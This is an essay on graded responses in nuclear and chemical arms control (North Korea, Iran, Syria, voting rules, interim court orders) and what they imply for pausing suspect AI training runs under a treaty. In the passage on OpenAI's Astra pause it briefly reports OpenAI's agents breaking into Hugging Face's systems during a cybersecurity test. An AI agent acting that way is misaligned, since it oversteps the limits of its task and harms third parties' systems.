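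At a data centre, the host could cover the screens while inspectors count the chips and choose some to test. Inspectors could re-run part of a declared job on a machine that never leaves the building. If one hall does classified work, the host could keep it closed but offer power records and evidence that the hall's network connections are too slow for it to take part in a large training run elsewhere.

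Managed access should also make refusals more informative, because fewer honest parties would need to refuse. If only 5% of them still did, compared with 80% of violators, a refusal would raise p from 10% to 64%. But violators might start accepting visits and use the restrictions to hide the breach. The body should therefore accept a restriction only if the inspectors could still tell a violator from a compliant party. In North Korea, looking around the ground floor again would have failed that test, because the inspectors needed samples from below it.

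Alternatives to inspection should have to pass the same test. In September 1993, a North Korean minister told Blix not to insist on "inspection only" and to propose other "ways and means", according to a United Nations document. The request was reasonable in principle, but by the end of 2001 the two sides had held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the key issues, according to the IAEA.

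Examining the reactor fuel in 1994 would have been a better alternative because it could have helped show whether North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, without anyone entering a military building. North Korea rejected the IAEA's method, although Pak's memorandum claims that the country unloaded the fuel in a way that kept later measurement possible. Military secrecy could explain why an honest government would close the waste sites, but it is a much weaker explanation for blocking checks at a reactor North Korea had declared. The refusal at the reactor was therefore stronger evidence than another refusal at the waste sites would have been.

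## How graded responses worked in nuclear and chemical arms control

The IAEA took 51 days to go from formally requesting an inspection in North Korea to finding a breach. Its dispute with Iran began in 2002 and is still open, and its Board has twice gone from questions to a finding to a Security Council referral. The Iran case shows what can happen to the evidence, and to the suspected activity, when a dispute stays at one stage for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a different test because its steps have written deadlines and include an inspection that other governments would find very hard to block.

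### Iran's first climb, 2002 to 2006

In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment increases the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges, the machines that do this, can produce weakly enriched fuel for power stations or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The purpose of an undeclared enrichment plant is therefore ambiguous, much like that of an undeclared cluster of AI chips.

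The IAEA responded with questions, visits and samples, which worked fairly well. By November 2003, Iran had acknowledged a centrifuge programme that went back 18 years. But the Board didn't find Iran in breach until 24 September 2005. It based that finding on failures the agency had already described in its November 2003 report, so the Board must have been almost certain of the breach for those 22 months.

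The Board had a reason to wait. Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and give inspectors wider access under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, and a finding might have ended both. In the five-response example, a similar risk would make sanctions worse than a pause even if the breach were certain. The Board voted for a finding only after Iran restarted part of the suspended work.

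On 4 February 2006, 133 days after the finding, the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran then ended the inspectors' wider access, so escalating the response left them with less evidence. The Security Council first required Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate, then imposed a series of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

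### Sanctions and the 2015 deal

The sanctions did not stop Iran from adding centrifuges. It ran its first linked group of 164 in early 2006, had about 3,000 by late 2007 and about 19,000 installed by the end of 2013. Inspectors could count the machines at declared sites but had fewer ways to learn about anything elsewhere.

In 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Sanctions on Iran were to end in stages as it rolled back specific parts of its programme under IAEA verification (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, *Compliance and Enforcement*, 2025). Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, using about 5,000 centrifuges. If inspectors were worried about an undeclared site, Iran had at most 24 days to resolve the matter under a special procedure.

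The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. The Trump administration argued that the terms were too weak, and some critics thought Iran could still hide work from the inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that IAEA reports verified that Iran kept complying at first, and that Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. In 2019, Iran openly resumed prohibited activities. In 2021, it ended the extra monitoring the deal had added, although ordinary inspections continued.

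The inspectors' reassuring results therefore didn't preserve the agreement. Even when a ladder lowers p for a compliant party, another party can decide that the agreement itself is inadequate.

### Old traces and a new stockpile

Meanwhile, the IAEA was investigating much older activities. Its inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. According to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, this inquiry began in 2018. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board adopted five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate fully.

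The samples did establish a good deal about Iran's past activities. The IAEA Board's June 2025 resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, records the agency's conclusion that three of the sites belonged to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. At one of them, Turquzabad, Iran kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 until 2018. Items were then removed from the site, and the agency doesn't know where they went.

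The inspectors had much less success establishing what had since happened to the material. They could not determine whether it had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside the agency's reach. The resolution accuses Iran of sanitising locations and giving inaccurate explanations. More visits to the same places might have added little, as in the earlier example of the violator who cleans the site before an inspection.

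While this dispute continued, Iran accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* notes that this is close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Inspectors knew about the stockpile because Iran had declared it and they had measured it. Iran's safeguards agreement required it to account for its uranium but did not limit how far it could enrich that uranium.

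The inquiry was about traces from a programme that had ended some 20 years earlier, while the most alarming material was in plain view. Better inspections would not have fixed this, because graded responses apply only to suspected breaches of the rules the parties have written. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it banned self-replication but allowed a developer to build up everything a self-replicating system would need.

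### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against.

As with North Korea, the Board's finding was mainly about cooperation. It found that Iran had repeatedly failed to cooperate over undeclared material and sites, and that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and it postponed its report to the Security Council.

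Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The order of events doesn't show that the finding caused the attack. UN Geneva was already reporting rumours of an impending Israeli attack in its account of the vote, and an air campaign of that size takes a long time to prepare. The finding may have affected the timing or made the attack easier to justify, but the dates alone can't establish that either.

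The strikes' effect on the evidence is much clearer. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the strikes began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June, for their safety. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA signed an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections. The IAEA's Board passed another resolution on 20 November, and Iran cancelled the arrangement the same day, according to the text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in November 2026. This was the second time Iran had responded to an escalation by withdrawing access, though nobody knows whether it would have let inspectors into the bombed sites under the Cairo terms.

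The IAEA's Statute obliges the Board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board's members remained reluctant to do so. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the British, French, German and American governments list five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 at which the Board postponed the report or did not make it. The Board finally voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding. In the first escalation, the same step had taken 133 days.

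The referral has achieved little so far. The Security Council met on 27 October, after Russia and China had voted against putting the matter on the agenda. NDTV calls the referral largely symbolic because either country can veto new sanctions. In mid-November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA reported that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, and asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards inspections. The agency had already used one of its strongest responses and was again making a request close to its mildest.

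Iran's refusal is difficult to interpret. Its ambassador said safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible", which could explain why inspectors can't enter a collapsed tunnel. But Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that Iran was also withholding access to every facility that had not been attacked, except the Bushehr power station.

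On the other hand, Trump has repeatedly threatened more strikes. An Iranian government with no plans for a bomb might still hide its uranium from people who could bomb it again, so the refusal is probably weaker evidence that it plans to build one than it would have been in peacetime. The agency has been unable to track the enriched uranium for about 18 months, and remote observation offers only partial reassurance. In October, Grossi said there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper.

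### Did the ladder buy restraint or time?

The table shows how long each stage lasted. The 2015 deal counts as a pause because it limited the suspected activity.

| Stage | Time | What the IAEA learned | What Iran did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and wider access, 2002–2005 | 3 years | Iran had hidden a centrifuge programme for 18 years | Suspended enrichment for most of the last two years |
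| Finding without referral, 2005–2006 | 133 days | Little | Resumed enrichment work |
| Referral and sanctions, 2006–2015 | 9 years | Output at declared sites, less about other places | Went from 164 centrifuges to about 19,000 |
| The deal in full effect, 2016–2018 | 2 years | More than at any other stage | Stayed within the limits |
| Questions about old sites, 2019–2025 | 6 years | Three sites belonged to a secret programme | Accumulated 440 kg of 60% enriched uranium |
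| Finding without referral, 2025–2026 | 454 days | Almost nothing about the declared uranium | Unknown |

Critics of graded responses can point to the last two rows of the table. The four governments behind the September 2026 resolution said the Board had given Iran more time at every step for over a year and that this had not improved cooperation. The earlier talks also offer some evidence for this view. Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's negotiations from 2003 to 2005 and later became president, told an Iranian audience that Iran had installed equipment at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan while talking to the Europeans. He was defending himself against hardliners who thought he had conceded too much, so he may have exaggerated.

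Defenders can point out that Iran suspended enrichment during the first round of questions and accepted strict limits and close monitoring after 2016. Some governments still regard delay as useful. In September 2025, as the Security Council considered postponing the return of sanctions, Pakistan's representative called "buying more time" a critically important prerequisite for progress, according to the United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)*.

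Both readings fit part of the record, but mild responses do not explain Iran's rapid expansion well, because the number of centrifuges grew fastest under sanctions, which are near the top of the ladder. Iran held back when it had agreed to a pause that inspectors could check, and it usually expanded its program when there was no pause, whether the official response was a question or a sanction.

It's hard to isolate the effect of policy here, because Iran's engineers had less experience in 2003 than in 2010 and the programme might have grown slowly at first under any policy. The sanctions may also have persuaded Iran to accept the 2015 deal. Still, the record suggests that a long inquiry should come with a pause, and that the pause has to be broad enough to cover preparatory work. Iran's suspension of enrichment didn't prevent it from finishing a plant that prepared uranium for enrichment.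 A developer that paused a suspicious training run could similarly spend the time building the data centre for the next one.

### The chemical ladder and its unused rung

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, all of which meet in the Conference of the States Parties. Its Executive Council has 41 members drawn from these parties. A technical secretariat carries out inspections.

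Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention includes the milder responses. A party that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification, and the other party must answer within ten days with enough information to address the doubt. The first party can also send its request through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can ask for more information or have the Director-General of the treaty's organisation set up a group of experts. If the party still has doubts 60 days after submitting its request to the Council, it can request a special session of the Conference.

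A party can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory without going through these steps first. The inspected government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border, and then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. Inspectors can monitor the exits while they wait, but a violator would still have about five days to destroy any evidence it could get rid of on site.

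Article XII lets the Conference restrict or suspend a party's rights under the Convention if the party fails to correct a problem after the Council has asked it to. For serious breaches, the Conference can recommend collective measures to the other parties, and it must bring particularly grave cases to the United Nations. After an inspection report, governments still have to decide whether there was a breach and what to do about it.

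As far as is publicly known, no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even when it suspected a violation. The United States has declared in its annual compliance reports that Russia and Iran are violating the Convention, but it has not requested an inspection in either country.

The usual explanation is that requesting an inspection would hurt the accuser too much. To name the right site, a government may have to reveal what its spies know. It also has to publicly accuse another government, which could demand an inspection in return. If the Council decides the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

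The accuser also risks a negative report. With five days to clean up and the right to cover sensitive equipment, a violator may have a good chance of passing. The report should then lower p only slightly, but the violator would present it as proof of innocence. A government that already has strong intelligence could easily end up in a weaker position than before it asked for an inspection.

The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but it did not deter Syria, so deterrence can't fully explain why no government has requested one. A simpler reason is that governments have found less confrontational ways to investigate. Each year without a request also makes the first one look more like an emergency measure, though the drafters intended these inspections to be available for ordinary doubts.

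### Questions about Alexei Navalny

States have made some use of the milder responses. In August 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell seriously ill on a flight in Siberia and was later taken to Berlin. German specialists found that he had been poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent. Laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding, as did an analysis arranged by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons at Germany's request.

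In October 2021, 45 parties used Article IX to send Russia formal questions about the poisoning. Russia replied within the ten days, but it did not accept that a chemical attack had taken place on its territory, and it sent its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The 45 parties said Russia had not answered their questions, but none of them then requested a challenge inspection.

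Russia replied by the deadline, but its reply could not change anybody's mind, because Russia would probably have denied responsibility whether or not its agents had poisoned Navalny. An inspection might not have helped much either, since the accusers would have had to name a laboratory where traces of the operation still remained a year after the poisoning.

The blood samples showed what had poisoned Navalny, which the questions to Russia could not. They didn't show who had ordered the poisoning. Other governments could obtain the samples because he was in a Berlin hospital. In an AI case, a copy of the suspected model could provide similar evidence if someone outside the developer's control had it.

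### Syria's improvised ladder

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. By 2016, inspectors had overseen the elimination of the chemical weapons stockpiles and production sites that Syria had declared. But they doubted whether the declaration was complete, and reports of new attacks continued.

The other parties did not request a challenge inspection. Instead, the treaty's organisation set up two new teams in 2014. One questioned Syria about gaps in its declaration, and the other, a fact-finding mission, investigated whether reported attacks had taken place. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues report that the mission examined 74 alleged attacks and confirmed 20. It did not assign blame, so separate bodies later identified the perpetrators.

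This division of labour let the organisation become confident that chemical weapons had been used before anybody had to accuse a government. It was also very slow. The organisation's investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to take specific steps, which it did not do. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

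The questions about the declaration lasted even longer. At the end of 2024, more than ten years after the questions began, the team still considered the declaration incomplete and inaccurate. The interim government that followed Assad's fall has promised to eliminate what remains of the programme, so the change of government may do more to settle these questions than the graded responses did.

### How votes set the real threshold

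When a council decides whether a case meets a treaty's standard of evidence, the number of votes required can matter more than the wording of the standard.

Suppose a council has 41 member governments, which all agree on the value of p. They disagree about how much harm a wrongful inspection would do, so each has a different threshold for supporting an inspection. The most willing government supports an inspection at 2%, the next at 4%, and so on up to 82%. Every government votes either for or against.

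| Voting rule | Supporters needed | The inspection goes ahead when p reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against | 11 | 22% |
| Simple majority | 21 | 42% |
| Same share as the nuclear test ban treaty | 25 | 50% |
| Two-thirds majority | 28 | 56% |
| Consensus | 41 | 82% |

The evidence and the governments' opinions are the same in every row, so the change in voting rule alone moves the threshold from 22% to 82%. If the suspected government has a seat on the council, consensus may be impossible however high p is, which is the problem with the rule in the MIRI draft.

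The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the rule in the top row for challenge inspections. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only within 12 hours of the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Council needs two-thirds of its members in favour to decide most other matters of substance, so an inspection requires much less support than action on its results.

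The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty makes an inspection harder to start than to continue. A party that suspects a secret nuclear explosion can request an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve it within 96 hours. Once the inspectors have begun work and sent a progress report, they may continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. Nobody has been able to use these rules, because the treaty hasn't entered into force.

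Whether an inspection goes ahead by default matters most when governments want to avoid taking sides. An abstention helps the accuser under the chemical rule, because it isn't a vote to stop the inspection, but it helps the accused under the test ban rule, which requires votes in favor. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board decides most questions, including whether a country is in breach, by a majority of those "present and voting", so abstentions count for neither side. The budget requires a two-thirds majority.

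The Board's recent votes on Iran show how much this can change. The Board has 35 members, so matching the test ban treaty's requirement of 30 votes out of 51 would take 21 votes in favour.

| Board resolution on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Enough under the test ban share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, censure | 20 | 2 | 12 | No |
| June 2025, breach finding | 19 | 3 | 11 | No |
| November 2025, demand for full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 | No |
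| June 2026, demand for access | 21 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| September 2026, report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Yes |

No more than three governments opposed any of the resolutions, but the breach finding of June 2025 would have fallen two votes short if it had needed the share of votes that the test ban treaty requires. Some of the countries that abstained might have voted in favour if their votes had been needed, since abstaining makes little difference when a resolution will pass anyway, but others might have voted against. A few undecided governments would therefore have had considerable power over whether Iran was officially in breach.

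The Security Council has a much higher threshold for sanctions, because any of its five permanent members can veto them. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a veto could instead restore sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *10,001st Meeting*). The sanctions returned at the end of September, over the objections of Russia and China. But a voting rule can only restore sanctions legally; it can't ensure that they are enforced. A year later, the UN committee responsible for them was "paralyzed", according to the headline of Kossaify (2026),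 *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

The veto also obstructed investigations of chemical attacks in Syria. In 2017, Russia used it to end the mandate of the joint UN team that was identifying the perpetrators. The following year, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by majority to create a new team inside the treaty's own organisation, where no country has a veto. A different group of governments was now deciding whether to look for more evidence, although the existing evidence had not changed.

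A generous voting rule doesn't ensure that challenge inspections are used. An inspection needs both a government willing to request it and a council that will let it proceed, so the effective threshold is the higher of the two. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the council's threshold very low, but no government has requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years, apparently because the threshold for making an accusation has been too high.

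The drafters of an AI agreement could let its technical body start an inspection itself, so that no government has to make the accusation alone. The IAEA's Director General already has this power and used it in North Korea, but no Director General appears to have formally requested a special inspection anywhere since. Officials can worry about a confrontation as much as governments do. The agreement could reduce that worry by requiring an inspection whenever measurable conditions are met, such as an unexplained gap above a fixed size in a data centre's computing records. Nobody would then have to decide that a particular government deserved suspicion, though the parties would have to agree on the size of the gap in advance.

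## When harm may come before the evidence

The strongest objection to a response ladder is probably that irreversible harm could happen before anyone confirms a breach. Even if an agreement triggered inspections automatically, inspectors would need days to enter a site and work out what they had found. In that time, the developer of a banned model could finish training it, copy it or publish it.

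AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a version of this problem against the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which rivals sabotage one another's dangerous AI projects. The plan depends on noticing them in time, and the article questions whether spying would be fast enough if a laboratory suddenly made a breakthrough. A government with worrying but unclear intelligence could wait for better information and risk being too late, or attack and find out afterwards that its rival was only stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. A ladder of responses adds options between waiting and attacking, but they help only if somebody can take them before the harm occurs.

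### Days on the ladder and days to a breach

Under the MIRI draft treaty, inspectors could enter a site on the sixth day after a clarification request, but the draft sets no deadline for analysing what they find. If the analysis takes four more days, which seems optimistic for re-running jobs and interviewing staff, the whole inquiry would take a round 10 days.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside monitored facilities, would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters and to a run 100 times the limit. Its times fall in proportion to the number of chips, which understates how long the largest clusters would take.

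| H100 chips | Run at the limit | Run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A determined government might be able to hide 10,000 chips. With that many, a run at the limit could start when the clarification request arrived and finish before the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging it. The same cluster would be less than a tenth of the way through the larger run when the 10-day inquiry ended. So the ladder leaves time to respond to some very large runs, which probably produce the most dangerous models. This may not last, because better algorithms keep increasing the capability a developer can get from a run of a given size.

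A finished training run can sometimes be reversed, because inspectors can supervise the deletion of a model that exists in only one building, but deletion can't be supervised this way once somebody has copied the model elsewhere. Suppose the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, fill one terabyte. A 25-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in a little over five minutes, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

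Publishing a model's weights is even harder to reverse. Scher and colleagues accept that it is not feasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so their draft only tries to prevent large modifications to those models.

### What waiting costs

Whether the body can afford to wait depends on how likely the harm is to arrive during the inquiry. Let H be the size of the harm and r the daily rate at which an undisturbed breach leads to it. If the inquiry takes t days, the expected cost of waiting is

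p × H × (1 − e^(−rt))

where e is about 2.718. The part in brackets is the probability that the harm happens within t days if there really is a breach.

Suppose that p is 30%, H is 100 and the inquiry takes 10 days. If a real breach has a 2% chance of causing the harm each day, it has an 18% chance of causing it during the inquiry, so the expected harm from waiting is about 5.4. At 0.2% a day, the chance is 2% and the expected harm is about 0.6.

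Suppose a precautionary pause would cause a compliant party a loss of 3. There is a 70% chance that the party is compliant, so the expected loss from the pause is 2.1. If the pause reliably stops the activity, it is worth ordering at a rate of 2% a day but not at 0.2%, and the break-even rate is about 0.7%. The two cases have the same evidence and the same potential harm, and differ only in how fast the harm could arrive.

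The earlier rule for moving up a rung gives the same result in terms of confidence. At 2% a day, the body should order the pause when p is above 14%. At 0.2% a day, it should wait until p is above 60%.

In the faster case, the pause is worth ordering if it has at least a 39% chance of stopping the activity. The chance may be lower than that if the work is probably at a hidden site.

When the harm could arrive within hours, the body should send the clarification request and the pause order together. At a rate of 50% a day, if the breach was real, waiting five days for a reply before ordering a pause would give a 92% chance of being too late, and waiting even one day would give a 39% chance.

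Nobody will know r precisely, and it probably won't stay constant. In the first week of a four-month training run, there may be little to steal or release. In the last week, the model is nearly finished and the developer may be preparing to publish it. The same suspicion might therefore justify no more than questions at the start of a run, but justify a pause near the end.

### What a pause can and cannot give back

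The usual answer to the timing problem is a precautionary pause. It is easier to reverse than most severe responses because the operator can switch the chips back on and resume training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. When the suspicion concerns one building, the pause is also much less disruptive if it halts only some of the party's clusters, as Baker and colleagues would allow.

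Besides the shutdown rule for chips that nobody can monitor, the MIRI draft lets the technical body pause an approved training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause doesn't require a suspected breach, and it lasts until the technical body considers the runs safe. But each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States and China could each cancel a pause on its own territory. A pause would reliably bind only countries without a seat on the Council.

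The main irreversible loss from a pause is time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind, which advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would have less and less to learn from it and would need about 12 months to catch up, rather than six. A 10-day pause would use up less than 3% of that time, while staying paused for a six-month inquiry would use up half. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and the follower's real speed could be quite different.

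Pausing only the suspected party's work lets its rivals gain on it. Drafters could require the accuser to stop comparable work for the same number of days, which would preserve the gap between the two countries. This would reduce the temptation to use accusations to slow a competitor, but it might also discourage some honest ones.

Pausing also carries a risk, because the paused party still has its chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that when an agreement detects breaches without physically preventing them, participants keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which they can redirect to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapses. In Gan's model, installed computing power also keeps growing during a pause, so work resumes with more of it than before. A party that lost patience with a long pause could therefore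 become dangerous quite quickly.

### How an international court orders interim measures

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, has a similar timing problem. Its cases usually take years, and what a government is trying to protect may be gone by the end. The Court can therefore order provisional measures, which require one or both sides to do something, or not to do it, until the final judgment.

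The Court first checks that it appears to have jurisdiction. The rights the applicant claims must be plausible, and the measures must be linked to them. There must also be an urgent risk of irreparable prejudice, meaning harm that could occur before the Court's judgment and that the judgment could not repair. The Court does not rule on the merits, so a government that loses at this stage can still win the case. The Court can also change or withdraw the order if the situation changes.

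A treaty body could use most of this test for precautionary pauses. Irreparable prejudice corresponds to harm the body can't reverse, and urgency corresponds to a high r. The body would have to decide whether the suspected activity would plausibly break the treaty if it is happening, but not whether the party is guilty.

The Court's plausibility requirement is mainly about the rights and much less about the facts, so a treaty would need to add a separate minimum standard of evidence. Otherwise a government could obtain a pause by describing a sufficiently frightening breach. The treaty would also need to require weighing the harm an order would do to a party that did nothing wrong. The Court's test doesn't explicitly include that harm, which ruled out the pause in the slower example above.

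The International Court of Justice can act quickly. In March 1999, Germany asked it to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona. The Court issued its order the next day without a hearing, but Arizona executed him anyway. In 2001 the Court ruled that its provisional measures are legally binding. Russia still ignored an order in March 2022 to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. The effect of a fast AI pause order would similarly depend on whether someone could confirm that the chips were off.

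Outsiders may also read an interim order as a verdict. After the International Court of Justice ordered provisional measures in South Africa's genocide case against Israel in January 2024, many people thought it had called the accusation of genocide plausible. Joan Donoghue, the Court's former president, later explained on the BBC that it had found only that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide. If governments came to treat a pause as a partial finding of guilt, even a week-long pause would damage an innocent party's reputation, giving it a much stronger reason to refuse to pause.

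### OpenAI's pause on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI imposed a precautionary pause on itself. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI defines a model with such capabilities as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

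OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations over the previous few days. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, while other work continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Fiegerman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, still wanted to make the model generally available and hoped the delay would not be too long.

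Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company was moving its safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It had also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, while smaller runs tested the safeguards. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

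On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold. It had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI planned to release the model soon, but to give only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber capabilities at first.

OpenAI also halted some training for two weeks that summer, but it attributes that pause to a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved.

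The Astra case is a good example of acting before the evidence is conclusive. The protective steps began 25 days before the formal designation and applied only to work that lacked the new safeguards. Each piece of work could resume once it met the requirements. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* calls the pause one of the first times a developer has publicly held back a model over security.

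The OpenAI case is much weaker evidence on whether rival states could do the same. OpenAI owned the model, ran the tests, could stop its own work overnight and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. A government that suspects a rival has none of this control, and the rival would have to accept an order to stop from somebody else. The critical threshold also differs from a red line because crossing it requires stronger safeguards but doesn't break a ban. OpenAI therefore had much less reason to deny the result than a government accused of cheating would.

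OpenAI has also described a much faster procedure for individual alerts. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the alert is of the highest priority, staff have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Even an hour would be too slow to stop somebody from copying the one-terabyte model in the earlier example over a fast connection. OpenAI therefore also isolates risky work from the internet, so that a single failure should not let anything out. When a breach can do its harm in minutes, the parties need these barriers beforehand, because a response that waits for a human decision will probably come too late.

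### Skipping rungs in an emergency

A treaty could let parties skip slower measures when time is short. In "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", the MIRI draft lets them carry out military strikes and other Protective Actions without waiting for milder measures. The government that wants to act decides whether there is an emergency. Almost any suspicion about a training run is time-sensitive in some sense, so the exception could cover most cases.

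A clause that allows force without any earlier step might also create emergencies. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government fears that its rival is about to attack and concludes that it should attack first. Such a clause leaves both governments less time to find out that they were wrong.

Lawyers who want a narrower exception can use a standard from 1841, when the American secretary of state Daniel Webster argued that anticipatory self-defence requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Under that standard, a government could not yet use force if it could still order a pause and check whether the chips were off, because it would have another choice of means.

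The cost-of-waiting example also shows a limit on what urgency can justify. If p is 30% and the harm is 100, the expected harm from waiting can never exceed 30, even if the harm would arrive within the hour. Suppose that force against a compliant party does 60 of damage, the same as wrongful sanctions in the five-response example, although a military strike would surely do more. With a 70% chance that the party is compliant, the expected damage is 42, so force would not be worthwhile however soon the harm would arrive.

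The result changes if the harm is much larger. If it were 1,000, waiting could do as much as 300 in harm. But a pause that prevented 90% of this would leave only 30 for force to prevent, and force would again do more harm than it prevented. An emergency is therefore usually a reason to go straight to a pause. The case for force is strongest when the suspected party has ignored a pause order. Ignoring the order would also raise p if honest parties normally obey.

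A different clause in the MIRI draft is a better model for emergency powers. When inaction would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Drafters could apply the same arrangement to pauses, so that the technical body could order one immediately and the governments would have a month to agree on whether to continue it. A suspected Council member could still let the order lapse, but inspectors would have had 30 days to examine the site. Drafters would have to suspend the member's veto over the technical body for that month, because the member could otherwise overturn the order on the first day.

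### Raising the alarm during training

Speeding up the steps of a response saves time only after somebody has noticed a problem. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a system which catches a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants chips to produce tamper-evident records of their use during training. He would add a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity and gradually escalating consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

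Large training runs suit this approach because they need thousands of chips, a lot of power and close coordination, all of which can leave evidence before the model is finished. If a problem appeared in the records during the first month of the 117-day run in the table, a 10-day inquiry could end more than two months before the training did, so the body might not need a pause.

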